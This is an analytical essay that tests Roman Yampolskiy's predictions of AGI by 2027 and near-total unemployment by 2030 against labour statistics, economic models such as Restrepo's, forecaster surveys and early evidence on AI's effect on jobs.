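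He could argue that many of the projects involve video, 3D models or sound, which AI was bad at, whereas plenty of office jobs consist mostly of text. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers judge AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from American occupations, and found broad, steady improvement. But an AI that can do many of an accountant's tasks still can't replace the accountant. He could also have meant that one person with AI can do the work of several, so that employers could cut 60 per cent of jobs without fully automating any of them. That is more plausible, but an AI used this way isn't a drop-in employee, and he offered no evidence for the 60 per cent figure.

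Physical work is a further problem for the prediction of 99 per cent unemployment. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that only 37 per cent of American jobs could be done entirely from home. Even a perfect AI would struggle to do the other 63 per cent without a body.

The claim was almost certainly false when he made it, at least if "replace" means doing the job alone. It is still unsupported in December 2026, because doing 41.3 per cent of selected freelance projects is much less than doing 41.3 per cent of jobs. This also weakens his argument that employers leave most automation unused. Unlike the videophone he cites, an AI that could take over most jobs did not exist in 2025, and that alone would explain why employers hadn't installed one.

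### What would count as a hit

Current systems clearly meet the weak version of AGI that Yampolskiy described to Bartlett, and probably also the average-person standard he gave Fridman. No system is yet a drop-in employee or a superhuman AI researcher, and none can do everything a person can, including physical work.

His forecast for 2027 should be judged by whether the drop-in employee exists. The forecast would be correct if, by 31 December 2027, an employer could buy an AI that does an ordinary computer-based job for months with no more supervision than a new recruit gets, and if this worked in most such occupations. It would be correct even if nobody had lost a job. It would be wrong if people still had to check and repair the AI's work as Epoch's staff do, even if the AI had proved many theorems. A lab's announcement that it had reached AGI shouldn't settle the matter.

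At the recent rate, the freelance score would double again in early 2027, to more than 80 per cent. But the last projects may be much harder than the first, and even a very high score would not settle whether AGI had arrived. Brand and Burnham argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that the tasks in such tests are too self-contained to show that AI could automate a whole profession. A better test would run for months, with vague instructions that change halfway through.

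Yampolskiy's prediction would be hardest to judge if, in late 2027, one lab had an AI system that outperformed human AI researchers, but ordinary offices still had nothing that could replace an accountant. The prediction would be wrong by his own test, but it might be off by only a few months if that system improved AI as fast as he expects.

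## Whether AGI would leave 99 per cent of people without work by 2030

Suppose the drop-in employee arrives on time, at the end of 2027. Yampolskiy still needs an argument to get from there to 99 per cent unemployment. The one he gave Bartlett goes roughly like this:

1. A drop-in employee costs almost nothing, so employers will choose it over a person.
2. Computer work goes first, and physical work follows with robots.
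3. Nobody can retrain for something safer. Earlier inventions were tools that people used, but AGI is itself a worker, and it can take any new job that the economy creates.
4. The only work left is for customers who want a human, and there is very little of it.

The third step separates him from people who worried about earlier machines. The grandchildren of farm workers could become programmers because farm machines couldn't do that work. If AGI can do any job a person can, it can do the new jobs too, so critics who only point out that technology created new jobs in the past haven't answered him. His case is weaker on price, on how much customers want work done by people, and above all on speed.

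### What 99 per cent would require

About 163.6 million Americans had jobs in November 2026, out of a labour force of 170.5 million. These totals are the October figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), adjusted for the November changes reported in Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). At 99 per cent unemployment, a labour force of the same size would have 1.7 million people in work, or one for every 96 who had jobs in November.

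To reach 99 per cent unemployment by the end of 2030, American employment would have to fall by about 67 per cent a year, starting now. Roughly 49 million people would still have jobs at the end of 2027, 16 million a year later and 5 million the year after that. If employers wait for AGI and it arrives at the end of 2027, employment would have to fall by 78 per cent a year for three years. Even if Yampolskiy's deadline is the end of 2032, more than half of the remaining jobs would have to disappear every year. In the Great Depression, American unemployment peaked at about 25 per cent.

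The official definition of employment makes the figure even harder to reach. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as employed if they did any paid work in the survey week, even an hour of babysitting.

The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, as most presumably would. With the same 1.7 million jobs, the rate would be 91 per cent if one in ten of the people without work kept looking, and 50 per cent if only one in a hundred did. Something similar happened on a tiny scale in November, when employers cut 6,000 jobs but the unemployment rate fell from 4.1 to 4.0 per cent because, as Rainey explains, thousands of people had left the labour force.

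The share of people aged 16 and over who have a job is a better measure of his prediction. It was 59.3 per cent in November, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report (Payrolls and Unemployment)* (2026), and would have to fall to about 0.6 per cent for his prediction to come true.

### Is AI labour free?

Yampolskiy calls AI labour free, but running an AI uses computing power (compute) that could be used for something else. In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Restrepo (2025) uses this fact to model the economy after AGI. In the model, AGI means that a finite amount of compute can replace a person at every kind of work. An employer will then pay a person at most what that compute is worth in its best other use. If the compute needed to do an accountant's work for a year could earn $8,000 elsewhere, the accountant can still get a job at up to $8,000 a year.

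This is a version of comparative advantage, the principle that you can benefit from trading with someone who is worse than you at everything, because your time is limited. It protects jobs only while compute is scarce. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second and a human brain's at 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup>. On those figures, all existing computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, and replacing every American worker would take at least 1,600 times as much compute. That would rule out 99 per cent unemployment by 2030, however capable the software was.

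But the comparison probably overstates the problem. Restrepo's capacity figure is based on a 2023 source, and the stock of chips has grown quickly since. An AI also doesn't need a brain's processing power to do a person's job, and models already finish some freelance jobs in minutes when people would take hours. Yampolskiy's $20 subscription is a better guide to the price of such work than the brain comparison.

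If compute is that cheap, people could in theory keep their jobs but earn too little to live on. Restrepo's model has no unemployment because wages fall until everyone who wants work has it. In real labour markets, minimum wage laws limit how far pay can fall. The American federal minimum comes to about $15,000 a year for full-time work, so nobody could legally hire the $8,000 accountant full-time. Comparative advantage is therefore an answer to Yampolskiy's prediction only if wages stay well above what people need to live on.

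Restrepo thinks that total wages would be at least as high after AGI as before. To prove this, he imagines a group of workers who separate themselves from the AGI economy and work as before. Their output would be worth at least their old wages, so a competitive economy must pay workers as a whole no less than that. He admits that the proof fails if these workers have to compete with AI for other scarce resources, such as land or energy. The proof also covers only total wages, so many individuals could still lose badly.

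Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, are less confident that workers would gain. They point out that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. They also doubt that workers would keep receiving the full value of what they produce if the owners of AI companies became powerful enough to shape politics.

*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) concludes that wages fall to zero as AGI replaces people, but its equation implies the opposite. Human and AI labour are complements in the equation, so a person's wage rises as AI labour grows, and rises without limit as human workers become scarce. Wages become very low only in models where the two are substitutes, such as Restrepo's. There, the wage falls to the cost of the compute that replaces the worker, which can be very small but is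 not zero.

### How fast would employers switch?

Yampolskiy concedes that deployment could be slow. Thompson and colleagues give a reason besides habit, which is that many tasks still cost far more to do with AI than with people. They cite an analysis of jobs that computer vision could already do, in which human workers remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halves every year. The best reply is that a company has to build and fit a computer vision system for each task, whereas a drop-in AI employee, by definition, needs no fitting.

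Another of their examples is out of date. To show that some abilities need enormous amounts of compute, they cited ARC-AGI-2, a test of learning unfamiliar rules, on which the best AI had scored 16 per cent. About a year later, in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test.

Another objection is that a few tasks can delay all the others. If AI does 95 per cent of a job, someone still has to do the rest, and that person becomes more valuable. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms that combine people and machines, where AI keeps improving at two abilities but stays poor at coordination. In the model, human coordinators keep their jobs by moving into teams of AIs, people whose strength is production leave work, and wages fall for both groups.

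Yampolskiy can answer that AGI would, by definition, be good at coordination too. He is right about the end point. Restrepo also expects AI to take over all "bottleneck" work, which is work that growth would stall without, such as producing energy. But the objection could explain why employment holds up until AGI arrives. In the version of Restrepo's model where automation is limited only by the need for better software, workers can earn a premium as long as one of their tasks can't be automated, then take a sudden pay cut when it can.

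### Customers and voters

Yampolskiy allows that some people will want a human to do the work, but his figure leaves only 1.7 million American jobs to meet that demand. The country has more than three million registered nurses. If patients insisted on a person for just over half of that work, nursing would take up all 1.7 million jobs, leaving none for teachers or priests. Thompson and colleagues mention athletes, whose struggle is part of what spectators pay for. They also note that as people get richer they spend more on health care, education and entertainment, where a human presence often matters.

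Restrepo is more sympathetic to Yampolskiy here. He asks whether people would insist on a human therapist if a tireless AI knew them perfectly and matched the world's best therapists. Many probably wouldn't. But he expects that some hospitality, live performance and similar work may still be done by people, partly because growth doesn't depend on it and compute has better uses. Yampolskiy's "tiny subset" could therefore be accurate for accountants but far too small for the economy as a whole.

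Politics is an even bigger obstacle. American governments employ more than 20 million people, and no competitor can put them out of business for keeping human staff. Even if every private job disappeared, governments would have to dismiss more than nine in ten of their workers for only 1.7 million jobs to remain. Legislators could also require doctors or judges to be human, or guarantee everyone a job. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that 57 per cent of the American public, but only 14 per cent of economists, would support a job guarantee.

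Yampolskiy's best reply is that companies and countries that protect jobs will lose to those that don't. That may be true over decades, but three years is very little time for voters to accept losing those protections. He could also say that laws won't restrain a superintelligence that nobody controls, but then unemployment would not be the main problem.

### Other forecasts

Few prominent forecasters predict unemployment anywhere near 99 per cent. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and raise overall unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent. Amodei expected powerful AI at about the same time as Yampolskiy expected AGI, so they disagree mainly about what happens to jobs afterwards.

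The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, said in 2025 that within five years AI would be able to do 80 per cent of the work in any economically valuable job. Like the more careful half of Yampolskiy's answer, this is a forecast of what AI will be able to do. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, also expects mass unemployment, as Fore reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right*. But Hinton advised people to train as plumbers when he appeared on *The Diary of a CEO* three months before Yampolskiy, so he seems to expect manual work to last longer.

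In his 2019 book *Narrative Economics*, the economist Robert Shiller, another Nobel laureate, traced how the fear that machines will take everyone's jobs has returned repeatedly since the nineteenth century. He also argued that the fear itself can do damage, because people who expect to lose their jobs spend less.

The best evidence of what specialists think is a survey that Karger and colleagues ran between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions and 401 members of the public to forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050. Respondents first gave forecasts based on their own expectations, then forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do.

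Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Their median forecast for unemployment in 2030 was about 5 per cent overall and 6 per cent in the rapid scenario. They also expected people to leave the labour force in that scenario, but about 56 per cent of adults would still have jobs, compared with the 0.6 per cent implied by Yampolskiy's figure.

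Many economists justified these forecasts by pointing to electricity and personal computers, which took decades to show up in productivity figures. That comparison assumes AGI is a tool, which Yampolskiy disputes because he thinks it is a worker. The survey also closed before most of the breakthroughs of 2026, and a median doesn't show how pessimistic some of the economists were. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario, they found about a one in seven chance that fewer than 45 per cent of adults would be working or looking for work in 2050, which would still be a much slower collapse than Yampolskiy predicts.

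They also found that experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI would improve. More capable AI is therefore unlikely to settle the argument until employers start using it.

### What has happened to jobs so far

American unemployment fell from 4.5 per cent in November 2025 to 4.0 per cent in November 2026, a year of rapid progress in AI. The share of adults with jobs fell by about 0.4 percentage points over the same period, but an ageing population could account for that.

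The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had YouGov survey 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, and about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. Three times as many credited AI with a promotion, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). But surveys like this miss the jobs that employers never advertised, which matter most to people starting out.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), the best-known study of young workers, uses monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider, to compare occupations that AI affects heavily, such as software engineering and customer service, with occupations that it affects less. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the heavily affected occupations fell by 16 per cent relative to the others, after allowing for firm-wide changes. Employment of experienced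 workers held steady.

In the paper's August 2026 revision, the gap for young workers on a simpler measure had widened from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026, according to a Chinese summary by 冷眸 (2026), in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*. The gap is between two groups of young workers, so it doesn't mean that 19 per cent of young people lost their jobs to AI. It comes mostly from employers hiring less, not from layoffs. It shrinks when education is taken into account, and part of it began before generative AI was in wide use. The paper reports no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

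Other researchers doubt that AI is the cause. Karger and colleagues note that Humlum and Vestergaard found similar declines for young workers in Denmark, but no strong link to whether a worker's own firm had adopted AI. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in recent American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people who hadn't been to college. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking didn't change the result.

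Both American studies could be right. A graduate who can't get a programming job may take a different one, which lowers employment in programming without raising unemployment. AI has probably made it harder to start a career in some occupations, but nobody has measured well how much harder.

None of this rules out a sudden collapse after AGI, because no employer has yet been able to hire a drop-in employee. But the pattern so far, in which employers hire fewer beginners and keep their experienced staff, is much too slow for Yampolskiy's deadline. Americans quit their jobs at a rate of about 2 per cent a month, mostly to take other jobs, so even if every employer stopped hiring, employment would shrink by less than a quarter in a year without layoffs. A fall of 67 per cent a year would require mass dismissals in nearly every industry, and these would show up in the monthly figures almost at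 once.

### Robots

Job losses in physical work should come with more warning, because manufacturers must first build the robots. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025, many of them for research, teaching or entertainment. The robots in commercial use mostly did simple, repetitive tasks. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, robots made by the American company Figure loaded metal parts for welding. At a warehouse in Georgia, Agility Robotics' Digit moved plastic bins.

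About 100 million Americans have jobs that they can't do entirely from home, if Dingel and Neiman's 2020 estimate still holds. If one robot working day and night could replace three of them, replacing them all by the end of 2030 would take about 34 million robots. For the United States alone, the number in use would have to double roughly every five months from the 2025 level. Not every manual job needs a humanoid, and carmakers already build about 90 million vehicles a year, so the total isn't absurd. But the factories, batteries and motors would have to be built first, and superintelligence would have only about three years to help if it arrived right after AGI in 2027.

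Yampolskiy replies that AI doesn't need robots to get physical work done, because it can already pay people over the internet to do it. But those people would then have jobs, which counts against his prediction of 99 per cent unemployment.
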